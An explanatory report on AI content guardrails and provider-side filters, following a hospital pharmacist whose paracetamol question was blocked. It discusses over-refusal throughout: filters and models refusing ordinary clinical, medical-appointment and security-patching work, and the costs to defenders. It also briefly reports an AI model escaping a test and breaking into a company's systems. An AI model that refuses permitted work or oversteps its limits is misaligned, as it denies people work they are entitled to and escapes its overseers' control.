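| `action` | `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` | The guardrail acted |
| `outputs` | "A safety filter withheld this answer. Call the medicines safety officer for a review." | The hospital's message to the pharmacist |
| `topicPolicy` | Self-harm, blocked | The hospital's denied topic matched |
| `contentPolicy` | Violence, confidence low, strength high, blocked | A weak match was enough because the filter was at its strictest setting |
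| `guardrailVersion` | 7 | The saved settings in force |
| `guardrailOrigin` | `REQUEST` | The assistant's software chose this guardrail |
| `guardrailCoverage` | 1,240 of 1,240 characters | The guardrail checked the whole answer |

The hospital gets notice, a reason code, the layer and a settings version, which is a good start for transparency, and it can write the pharmacist a useful message. If the pharmacist sees only "I can't help with that", the hospital either wrote that message or left a default in place.

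The response also shows that the hospital needs to fix both the violence filter and the denied topic. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at high strength blocks even a low-confidence match. Lowering the violence filter to medium would let the paracetamol answer past that filter, but the denied topic would still block it. An administrator who changed only the violence setting might wrongly conclude that the change had failed.

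Explainability is weaker. Bedrock returns the matching text for word lists and personal data, but not for harm categories or denied topics. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the dose, the word "overdose" or the standard warning at the end triggered the denied topic. Denied topics also have no confidence level, so the hospital can't tell a borderline match from an obvious one.

The lack of scores has also limited outside testing. With scores, a researcher can work out how a filter would perform at every threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrails but left out measures of performance across thresholds because several services, including Bedrock's and Azure's, didn't expose explicit scores.

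Amazon has since added numeric scores, but in a separate service that leaves the threshold to the customer. AWS announced it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service never blocks anything itself. The hospital's software can decide to block an answer, retry or ask a person.

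The new service would still not give the hospital a self-harm score, because it offers the same five harm categories and no denied topics. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows that the service marks the exact position of personal data but not of violent or hateful text. The response format in AWS's *Using the API* has no version field. A hospital that wants both a score and a settings version has to call both services or add its own version number to the log.

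### Features that customers have to switch on

By default, the hospital's AWS activity log, CloudTrail, records when someone called the model, but not that a guardrail blocked the answer. An auditor would have little to examine a month later. Three optional features provide much of the missing information.

The first is the trace, a detailed report that comes back with the model's response. AWS's *Test your guardrail* explains that the customer has to enable the trace and that it includes the output the guardrail blocked. The hospital could save that output and let the medicines safety officer release it. Without the trace, the software that called the model receives only the replacement message.

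CloudTrail can also record each guardrail check. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that the hospital has to turn this on and pay extra for it. The sample entry contains the category, confidence and action but not the text.

The hospital can keep the text by turning on invocation logging, which saves requests and responses in the hospital's own cloud storage. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says that this too is off by default, and that AWS stores the logs until the customer deletes the logging configuration. Invocation logging covers calls to a model, but it misses separate calls to the guardrail and calls through one of Bedrock's newer endpoints. The hospital should block a test answer and check that the log contains the withheld text, not just the message that replaced it.

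Google has a similar arrangement in Model Armor, where the template that holds a customer's filter settings has two logging switches, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. One logs prompts, responses and verdicts. The other logs every time someone creates, reads, changes or deletes a template, which would help an auditor find out who lowered a threshold.

Such logs cost money, and the hospital's would contain patients' details, so a company can have good reasons to leave them off at first. But if it never turns them on, it can't blame the vendor for the lack of a record when something is blocked.

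A gateway can also discard evidence that the guardrail supplied. WSO2's gateway has a setting that controls whether the response includes Bedrock's assessment. LiteLLM, another gateway, removes Model Armor's raw response from error messages, debugging logs and traces unless the customer asks for it. This protects sensitive text, but even an administrator who has configured Model Armor carefully may find only a generic error in the gateway's log.

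Companies can also leave observe-only modes unused. AWS added one to Bedrock in 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*). Customers can set it separately for prompts and responses, and AWS recommends using it to find false positives before a guardrail goes live. Google Cloud's Model Armor has an equivalent mode called "inspect only", but it inspects and blocks by default.

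Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service that checks a message without generating an answer. The hospital could use it to test new rules on last month's questions without affecting anybody.

### Gaps that no setting closes

A numbered version of a Bedrock guardrail preserves the customer's settings even if the customer later edits the guardrail, but it doesn't freeze the models behind the filters. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says that AWS periodically updates those models and that the updates apply automatically.

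Suppose version 7 passed the paracetamol answer in August and blocked it in October. The hospital's settings were the same both times, so the cause may be a change in Amazon's guard model. Going back to version 6 would restore the hospital's older settings but not the older model.

Automatic updates let AWS respond quickly to new attacks without waiting for every customer to update. AWS advises customers to keep testing their guardrails, but tests would only detect a change. The hospital would need a way to stay on the old model for a few weeks, and AWS's documentation describes no such option.

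When more than one guardrail checks the same text, the CloudTrail log entry doesn't identify which guardrail produced which result. If the hospital's assistant has its own guardrail and the hospital group's head office enforces another, the entry lists a result from each in no fixed order. If only enforced guardrails apply, the fields for the guardrail's identity and version contain only the word "ENFORCED". AWS advises customers to look at the trace instead, which helps only if the hospital enabled it before the block.

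Microsoft explains that a customer attaches one of its guardrails to a model by name and can later update the guardrail's settings. The same name could therefore refer to different rules in August and October. The hospital can avoid this by creating a new guardrail for every change, with a version number in its name.

With NeMo or Llama Guard, a hospital that runs everything itself can keep the old model file and software for as long as it likes. But it also has to do the work that AWS does for its customers, including updating the guard when new attacks appear.

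### Who can loosen a filter or release an answer

In Bedrock, the customer decides who may edit a guardrail. A head office can also make a guardrail mandatory for every model call, according to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*. This stops a careless team from removing a filter, but it may also stop the team running the pharmacist's assistant from fixing a wrong block. That team can use the `guardrailOrigin` field to find out whom to ask.

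Microsoft keeps more control over its filters, which it applies by default to nearly all Azure OpenAI models. A customer can relax them to block only high-severity text, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off completely or have it label text without blocking it, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. A Microsoft support moderator, replying to Subramanya (2025) in *How can we turn off content moderation policy for LLMS*, wrote that approval typically goes only to "managed enterprise customers".

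In a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described using Azure to transcribe psychology and psychiatry sessions for licensed clinicians. The filters blocked material that the clinicians had to document. Müller asked for an exception and was told that support had forwarded the request, but then saw no change. The post is one customer's account, so it can't show how often customers report a wrong block without getting it reversed.

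*Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports refusals of ordinary requests, including booking medical appointments, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their most permissive level. The filters may not have caused these refusals, because Microsoft's filters normally return an error or a special status, and the application instead received an ordinary sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." If the main model wrote that sentence, no filter setting would have prevented the refusal.

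Some complaints are easier to resolve. When Rehman (2025) described trouble with customers' personal information, a Microsoft support moderator blamed the default medium threshold, acknowledged that it can block legitimate inputs, and recommended a custom filter.

A hospital can also get much of the benefit of an observe-only mode without special approval, because Microsoft's filter can label text at severity levels it is set not to block. The hospital could set the filter to block only high-severity text and have its own software hold medium-severity answers for review. If the paracetamol answer were labelled "self-harm, medium", the hospital would already have the full text and could release it at once.

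Whether staff can release a single blocked answer generally depends on which program does the blocking. When an application calls Model Armor directly, Google Cloud describes the product as a detector, so the hospital's software has the text and controls what happens to it. When Google builds the check into its own model service, Model Armor can block the answer itself. Bedrock can likewise either check an answer the hospital already has or screen it before it reaches the hospital.

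The first arrangement makes reversal much easier, but it relies on the hospital's programmers to act on every verdict. If they forget a check in one part of the application, nothing stops the answer. In either arrangement, a block on the question is harder to reverse than a block on the answer, because the hospital may have no answer to release and must then rerun the question with an exception in place.

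Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that customers can't disable Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material.

### Automated Reasoning checks

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, the vendor checks mentioned earlier, turn a policy into formal logic and come closer than any guard model to giving a reason that an auditor can verify. *VERAFI* (2025) traces them to a method in which a language model translates written rules into SMT-LIB, a standard notation that a logic program can process.

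#### From a written policy to a finding

Suppose the hospital's handbook contains the sentence "Clinical staff who have completed medicines training may see toxic doses." The process described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* would work roughly as follows.

1. AWS extracts the ideas in the sentence as variables. Here they are `isClinicalStaff`, `trainingComplete` and `maySeeToxicDoses`, each of which is true or false.
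2. It turns the sentence into a rule: if `isClinicalStaff` and `trainingComplete` are both true, then `maySeeToxicDoses` is true.
3. The hospital reviews the rules, tests them and saves a numbered version.
4. A pharmacist writes, "I've finished my medicines training. Can I see toxic doses?" and the assistant wrongly answers no. Several language models translate this exchange into premises (the pharmacist is clinical staff and has finished the training) and a claim (`maySeeToxicDoses` is false).
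5. A program called a solver checks the claim against the rules. The rule and the premises require `maySeeToxicDoses` to be true, so the claim is invalid.

The finding lists the premises, the claim, the rule the answer contradicts and the policy version. An auditor can repeat the last step by hand.

Write *R* for the rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the claim. The main results then mean:

| Result | Logical meaning | Example |
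|---|---|---|
| Valid | *R* and *P* imply *C* | The assistant tells a trained pharmacist "yes" |
| Invalid | *R* and *P* imply that *C* is false | The assistant tells a trained pharmacist "no" |
| Satisfiable | *R* and *P* allow *C* to be true or false | The assistant says "yes" to a pharmacist who didn't mention training |
| Impossible | *R* and *P* can't all be true | The question says that the training is both finished and unfinished |
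| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about *P* or *C* | "I've done the course", when there are several courses |

There are two more results, for text that is too complex and for text that the models couldn't translate.

The "satisfiable" result is especially useful because it comes with one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. Comparing them would show that the answer depends on the training, so the assistant could ask about it. Together, the two scenarios form a counterfactual explanation, and the solver guarantees that it follows from the rules.

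#### Where the translation can go wrong

The guarantee covers only the solver's step. Language models do the translating, and AWS acknowledges that they can make mistakes.

One risk is that the translation produces a wrong rule. Suppose the handbook says "Only clinical staff who have completed medicines training may see toxic doses". The correct rule is that if `maySeeToxicDoses` is true, then the person is trained clinical staff. If the translation misses "only", it produces the reverse: if the person is trained clinical staff, then `maySeeToxicDoses` is true. When the assistant tells a receptionist that they may see toxic doses, the correct rule would make that claim invalid, but the reversed rule makes it merely satisfiable, even though the solver is working correctly.

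AWS produces a "fidelity report" to help customers catch such mistakes. It links each rule to the sentences it came from, and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS designed the report for people who can't read formal logic, so the medicines safety officer could use it. The officer should still check the rules, because the overall score can be high even when a rule leaves out the word "only".

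The models can also misread a question. AWS gives the example of an employee who mentions two years of service when the policy measures service in months. If the description of the length-of-service variable doesn't explain how to convert years to months, the models may assign the wrong value or none. AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

Each translation gets a confidence score, the share of models that produced logically equivalent versions. If five models translated the pharmacist's question and four agreed, the score would be 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the result would be "translation ambiguous". With a threshold of 0.5, the solver would use the majority version, and AWS would add a warning about the disagreement.

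However, if all five models overlook the same word, they agree on a wrong translation and the score is still a perfect 1.0. *FOL-Proof* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring a translation to be logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the sentence. Its method derives the readings through linguistic analysis instead of relying on a vote among models, and it can abstain when the check is inconclusive. The method still assumes that every reading it derives is acceptable.

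A "valid" result covers only what the variables can express. AWS's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may come back "valid". A hospital equivalent would be "I can see toxic doses because I'm using a pharmacist's login". Findings list any parts of the text that the models recognised but couldn't translate, so the hospital's software should treat such a list as a warning even when the result is "valid".

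#### What the checks can't settle

Automated Reasoning checks would not explain why the self-harm filter originally blocked the pharmacist, because they test whether an answer agrees with written rules, not whether a text is dangerous. They could help determine whether the user is entitled to the answer. But they do not verify the facts they are given, and anyone can type "I'm a pharmacist", so the hospital's software would have to supply the job title from the staff login.

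The checks also return findings rather than blocking anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* The customer's software then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks for more information. The checks work only in US English and only on complete answers, so the hospital couldn't display text as the model writes it. They suit stable rules about eligibility, leave or access far better than judgements about tone or intent.

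AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. That is the best case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the checks mark a correct answer invalid or a wrong one valid. A hospital should measure both error rates on its own policy. AWS also calls the product the "first and only" safeguard of its kind, but this is a seller's comparison with its competitors and doesn't show which product makes fewer mistakes.

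### How often these guardrails flag harmless text

AWS publishes some figures for its ordinary content filters, but not how often they block harmless text. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports over 78% recall and over 88% balanced accuracy for the newer "Standard" version across 14 common languages. Recall is the share of harmful text that the filter catches, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless text that the filter passes.

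This makes it possible to estimate the missing figure. If recall is 78% and balanced accuracy is 88%, the filter passes 2 × 88 − 78 = 98% of harmless text and wrongly flags about 2%. The estimate is rough because AWS gives both numbers as minimums. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests with 100 violations, such a filter would correctly block 78 requests and wrongly block about 2,000, so about 96% of its blocks would be wrong.

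Much of the outside evidence concerns guard models that anyone can download, above all Llama Guard.

| Test | Guardrail | Harmless prompts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HE-Guardrail* | Llama Guard | 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval | 1.4% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | Llama Guard | 1,000 from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals | 2.2% |
| *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* | Llama Guard | Writing, reasoning and general knowledge tasks from Just-Eval | About 2% |
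| *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* | PerplexityGuard | The same tasks | About 12% |
| *TRACE* | PolyGuard-8B | Safe prompts from a benchmark for reasoning models | 9.1% |

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) both show Llama Guard wrongly flagging about 2% of tidy, general prompts. A small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged far more, 7.4%, in Li and colleagues' medical test, though the version may account for part of the difference.

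In the *HE-Guardrail* test, JBShield flagged 1 of the 1,805 harmless prompts and GradSafe flagged 3, compared with 33 for Llama Guard. But they also stopped fewer attacks, and the paper attributes their low false-alarm rates to more permissive rules.

*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on questions put to reasoning models and on those models' reasoning and final answers. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content. PolyGuard-8B was among the more balanced on questions, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones, but its F1 score fell to 29.9 out of 100 on final answers, where YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 35.2. The paracetamol block happened at the answer stage, so a hospital that compares products by their results on questions could choose the wrong one.

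Checking only questions is a poor way around this. When a filter stops a risky question before it reaches the main model, the model can't give a safe and useful reply, such as where to find urgent help. Li and colleagues call this "the cost of mechanical blocking" in their medical tests. They saw it with both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma across all the main models they tried, and they attribute it to filtering questions alone.

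Commercial products are harder to compare. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 safety products on the market in the summer of 2024 but could test only seven, mostly open-source tools and trial versions. One company, Lakera, gave the researchers free access to its paid product. Performance varied widely, and some products had very low thresholds for calling a prompt malicious.

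OpenAI's model and some of the open-source ones scored high on accuracy in that test, but the researchers attribute this largely to their test set, which contained more malicious prompts than harmless ones. If 900 of 1,000 test prompts are malicious, a filter that blocks everything is 90% accurate. The same filter would be 0.1% accurate on the hospital's 100,000 requests, because only 100 of them break the policy. A buyer should therefore ask each vendor what share of harmless text its filter blocks, measured on text as close as possible to the buyer's own and at the threshold the buyer plans to use.

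## Filters that model providers build into their services

Suppose the hospital moves its assistant to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets the hospital's software call the model. The hospital can still configure its own guardrail however it likes. But Anthropic also checks requests and answers with its own guard models, which it calls classifiers, and the hospital can't change their rules or thresholds or switch them off.

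If one of these classifiers blocks the pharmacist's question about paracetamol, the hospital has only the information and remedies that Anthropic chooses to provide. OpenAI and Google run similar filters.

### What Anthropic discloses about a refusal

In 2025, when an Anthropic classifier stopped an answer, the response ended with the status "refusal" and no message, so developers had to write their own without knowing the reason. They also had to remove or rewrite the refused part of the conversation, or the refusals would continue.

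By late 2026 Anthropic disclosed more about its refusals. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal can include one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms, which covers the rest of the usage policy. It can also include a short explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." That sentence only restates the category, so it is a reason code rather than a rationale. The category and explanation are both null when a refusal fits none of the five categories, and Anthropic says this behavior is permanent.

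| What the hospital needs | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a filter acted | Yes | Yes |
| Category | No | Usually one of five, otherwise null |
| Explanation | No | A short description, otherwise null |
| The text that triggered the filter | No | No |
| Score and threshold | No | No |
| Version of the policy or classifier | No | No |
| Rate of wrong blocks | No | No |

The paracetamol question could fall under biology, because Anthropic restricts toxicology, or under general harms, which include self-harm. From the category, the hospital would at least learn which concern to address, but not how close the decision was or whether the classifier has changed since last week.

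The medicines safety officer also has nothing to release, because there is either no answer yet or only unfinished text, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. The only way to help the pharmacist is to ask the question again, usually with a different model.

### How fallback works

With the simplest setting, Anthropic's automatic fallback to another model works like this:

1. The hospital's software sends the question to Fable 5 with fallback switched on.
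2. A classifier declines the question and reports a category, such as biology.
3. Anthropic's server looks up the model it recommends for that category. If there isn't one, the refusal stands.
4. The server sends the same question to the recommended model. If that model is too busy or the hospital has reached its usage limit, the hospital gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly.
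5. If the second model answers, the reply names it and includes a marker that shows which model declined and under which category.
6. The server remembers for about an hour which model answered, and sends later questions in the same conversation straight to it.

Developers can instead list up to three fallback models. Where the server doesn't offer fallback, as with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the developer's software has to make the second request.

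The last step saves money, because Fable 5 would predictably decline again at every turn of the conversation. The server stores a hash of the conversation, not its text. But this step makes it easy to leave users uninformed. If the pharmacist then asks about a complicated dosing schedule, the weaker model answers that too, but the reply contains no marker because no model declined. An assistant that shows a notice only when it finds the marker would warn the pharmacist about the first answer but not the second. Every reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the hospital should use that to decide when to show a notice.

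### Refusals that look like successes

Anthropic's refusals arrive with HTTP status 200, the code web servers send when a request has worked. Monitoring software that counts errors will miss them, so the hospital's dashboard could show no errors while pharmacists got no answers. When a customer submits requests as a batch, even a refused request comes back labelled "succeeded".

Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to raise an alert when the two counts diverge. If there are 100 refusals in a day and the fallback model answers 90 of them, 10 questions went unanswered. But if the server also sends 30 later questions straight to the fallback model, the log will show 120 fallback answers for 100 refusals, which obscures the 10 unanswered questions unless the developer counts those 30 separately.

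An agent may call other models while it uses tools, and those calls don't inherit the fallback setting. A task can therefore stop halfway even when the developer has switched fallback on for the main request.

### Whether a weaker model's answer counts as a reversal

For the paracetamol question, a fallback answer is probably as good as the original would have been, since the toxic dose is in standard reference works. Fallback would reverse the block for this one pharmacist in seconds, compared with the 23 minutes that the medicines safety officer took.

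The loss can be large on harder work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the later model Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5, the fallback for biology, scored 29.0%. The gap was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, where they scored 60.9% and 56.6% without tools. A researcher diverted to the fallback in the middle of a difficult analysis might get a much worse result and not notice.

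Fallback also doesn't establish whether the block was a mistake. It can be so quick because it treats the pharmacist and a poisoner the same way. Anthropic considers the weaker model safe enough for either, so it doesn't have to decide who deserves the stronger model's help. The fallback model can also refuse, and if every model on the list refuses, the user gets only the last refusal.

Fallback can count as a release if the second model's answer is good enough for the purpose, but it is never a rollback, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. A hospital could check the quality of the answers by running a sample of its permitted clinical questions through both models and having pharmacists compare the results.

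### Why Anthropic charges for some refusals

If a classifier declines a request before the model writes anything, Anthropic charges for the request when the refusal's category is biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction. It doesn't charge when the category is cybersecurity or general harms, or when the refusal has no category. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the request and the text already written, whatever the category.

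Anthropic says that charging for refused requests disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since people who probe a filter thousands of times must pay for each attempt. The deterrent looks weak for short probes. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 refused questions of 400 tokens each would cost $40. An honest customer whose request includes 200,000 tokens of documents could pay $2 for a single refusal.

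To justify charging honest customers, Anthropic says it measures "low volumes of false positives" in these three categories, but gives no figures. A low volume of false positives can also still be a large share of refusals. If a filter refused only 200 requests a day and 100 of those refusals were mistakes, half the charges would be for mistakes.

The count may also leave out toxicologists, whose work Anthropic restricts on purpose. The hospital would pay for the refusal if the classifier labelled the paracetamol question "biology", but not if it chose "general harms".

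Anthropic says it may change the list of charged categories as it continues to measure false positives. Publishing those measurements would let customers judge whether the charges are fair.

### The August change to Fable 5's biology filter

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards were stricter than ideal. In Constantin (2026), *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users describe harmless requests that triggered the filters and sessions that stopped mid-task.

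For the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from restricted content. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends). The announcement summarises the rules but doesn't include their full text, which a hospital would need to predict what the classifier will block.

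Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in testing. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it says that the filters act 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 600 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks before the change were on harmless basic questions, the first description means that the total fell by 850, while the second means that it may have fallen by only 510, or 51%.

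Central control has an advantage here, because one correction reached every customer at once and required no work from the hospital. But the hospital had to wait about two months for the correction and had no way to get it sooner.

Anthropic later reported that its cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often in an average session with its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The filters still divert several other tasks to weaker models, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability).

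### Exemptions for security work

Security teams often need help that these filters block, because they study malicious software, test whether a weakness is real and attack their own systems before somebody else does. Anthropic lets them apply for looser filters through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which it divided into three tiers in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
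|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Applicants must prove their identity, which for individuals means a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will rule out long-lived keys. These conditions make sense because a stolen account with loose filters would be very useful to an attacker.

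Anthropic also requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations already exempt from retention for its most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work. Approval for looser access covers only the customer's own systems. A company needs separate approval to use that access in a service for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts to the model.

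An approved team can still be blocked. One customer published the approval email it received in September, before the tiers existed. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing and similar work, but kept them for ransomware and for the systems that attackers use to control hacked computers. It linked to a form for reporting false positives and promised that its staff would "review the specific block". This is close to an appeal against a single refusal, though the email gave no deadline. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

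The programme wouldn't help the pharmacist, because it loosens only the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's similar programme for life sciences is for professional research and development, so answering clinical questions on a ward may not qualify.

#### What defenders complain about

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that these filters slow down defenders while attackers choose models that don't refuse. The main example is an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, but the change delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations don't have the skills to switch so quickly.

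An exemption helps during a break-in only if the team already has it, because even a two-day review is too slow. Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, advises teams to track how often their models refuse requests and to keep a model available that won't refuse them.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) is an angrier complaint from a software engineer. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the filters stopped it while the engineer was working on a fix. This block looks like a mistake by Anthropic's own standard, which says that everyday secure development, including patching known issues, doesn't require verification.

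The engineer objected to handing over a passport, giving up any exemption from data retention, and waiting days for a possible refusal. The objection about identity is accurate, but the one about retention is overstated for organisations that already have the exemption. An individual developer is unlikely to have one. The engineer eventually fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, another downloadable model, so the filter delayed the repair and led a paying customer to go elsewhere.

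Customers who reach Claude through another company's product can find it harder to apply for an exemption. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user reports that Anthropic's application form sent them back to Cursor, where they found no way to apply. A reply said that the option was in development and would go to enterprise teams first. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* now explains how an organisation's administrator can apply, and warns that requests to the exempted models lose zero data retention and Cursor's privacy mode.

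Bank customers face some of the same friction. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the programme to the "know your customer" rules, under which banks identify account holders, learn what their normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely.

### OpenAI's scores and account limits

OpenAI offers one filter that customers control and others that they don't. The first is its free moderation service, which scores text and leaves the customer to decide what to block. It gives separate scores for self-harm in general, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm, so the hospital could be strict about messages that express intent and more lenient about answers that mention a dose. The scores for an answer arrive only when it is complete. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores, so the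 hospital would have to recheck its thresholds from time to time.

If the fixed checks repeatedly flag an organisation's requests as highly dangerous, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The hospital can attach a coded identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block one person instead of everyone.

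When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has violated its policies, it blocks that person's identifier, and it says that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Blocking individuals protects a hospital that uses the service, but puts its pharmacists at some risk. The blocks currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which is close to the ordinary work of a pharmacist who specializes in poisons. If OpenAI made a mistake, that pharmacist could lose access with no documented way to get it back.

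OpenAI's cybersecurity limits are temporary. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer who loses access gets the error code `cyber_policy` and can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. If the customer supplies identifiers, a person reviews the case and OpenAI sends warnings before it cuts off an individual user.

OpenAI has also changed what happens to a flagged request. Earlier in 2026, it said on its *Cyber Safety* page that it might reroute suspicious coding requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Some of its apps couldn't yet display a notice of the switch. By June, OpenAI offered the option to retry on a weaker model and promised not to switch models silently. But it said that a series of risky requests could trigger extra checks on everything an account sent, including questions unrelated to biology or security.

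Users who think a check is wrong can press a thumbs-down button or, if it keeps happening, write to support. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks them to include the exact message, the time and the request ID. A hospital should therefore log all three, because its pharmacists are unlikely to have written them down.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has an access programme for security work, called Daybreak. The Blue tier covers defence and the Red tier covers authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a physical security key. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so individual defenders using those models still get the standard filters.

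### Google's fixed and adjustable filters

Google separates its own rules from the customer's more clearly. According to its *Understand and configure safety settings*, all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that customers cannot change. Developers can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Self-harm comes under dangerous content, so the hospital could decide how to treat the paracetamol answer. It might not have to do anything, because Google's *Safety settings* says the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

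When a filter blocks something in that version of the API, the request fails with an error, which ordinary monitoring will catch. On Google Cloud, customers who turn on an adjustable filter also get scores. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked response scored 0.95 for the probability that it was dangerous and 0.43 for severity. The hospital could use such scores to work out whether a different threshold would have let an answer through. A fixed filter returns only a code, such as `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`.

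Google also says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model after releasing it. An auditor who replays an October block on the same model in November can therefore expect the same filter. AWS doesn't promise this for Bedrock. But a fix for wrong blocks may have to wait for Google's next model.

A new model can also block content that earlier models allowed. In 2025 Techzine reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had stopped working for an app that helps victims of sexual violence record what happened to them, even though the developer had set the filters to allow such content. This is one developer's account, and the cause may have been the model's training rather than the filters, since the model had also begun to refuse general mental health support.

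Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected defenders, including healthcare providers, early access to advanced models for security work. The hospital might therefore qualify, but it would have trouble finding out in advance. When Google restricted an earlier security model to chosen partners in July 2026, it hadn't published its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

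| Fixed filters | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a block arrives | A successful response marked "refusal" | An error, or a message in the app | An error or a reason code |
| Reason | One of five categories, or null | A code for cybersecurity, otherwise often general | A short code |
| Score | No | No | No |
| Possible effect on later requests | A weaker model for about an hour | Loss of access for a user or a whole organisation | None described for a single block |
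| Access for vetted defenders | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind Program |

### The case for leaving final control with the provider

Providers argue that some misuse is too dangerous to leave to each customer's settings. Anthropic says its tests found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Such a person can pose as a researcher, because much real research looks dangerous. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, grow the germ they want to stop, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

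The earlier rule for when to block, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), helps explain why customers might choose badly. If a missed violation could cause a million times as much harm as a wrong block, the filter should block whenever the chance of a violation is above about one in a million. But most of that harm would fall on people outside the hospital. A hospital that counted only its own losses would set *L* far too low and block too little.

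One careless customer that switches the filter off could also give attackers a way around it, even if the provider's other 9,999 business customers keep it on. An attacker would need only to find that customer or steal its API key. The provider can also see patterns across many accounts that no single customer could see.

Anthropic says it would have had to hold back Fable 5 for weeks or months without a strict filter. By its account, biologists put up with wrongly blocked requests so that everyone else could use the model sooner. This tradeoff is reasonable for a short time but becomes harder to defend the longer the filter stays broad.

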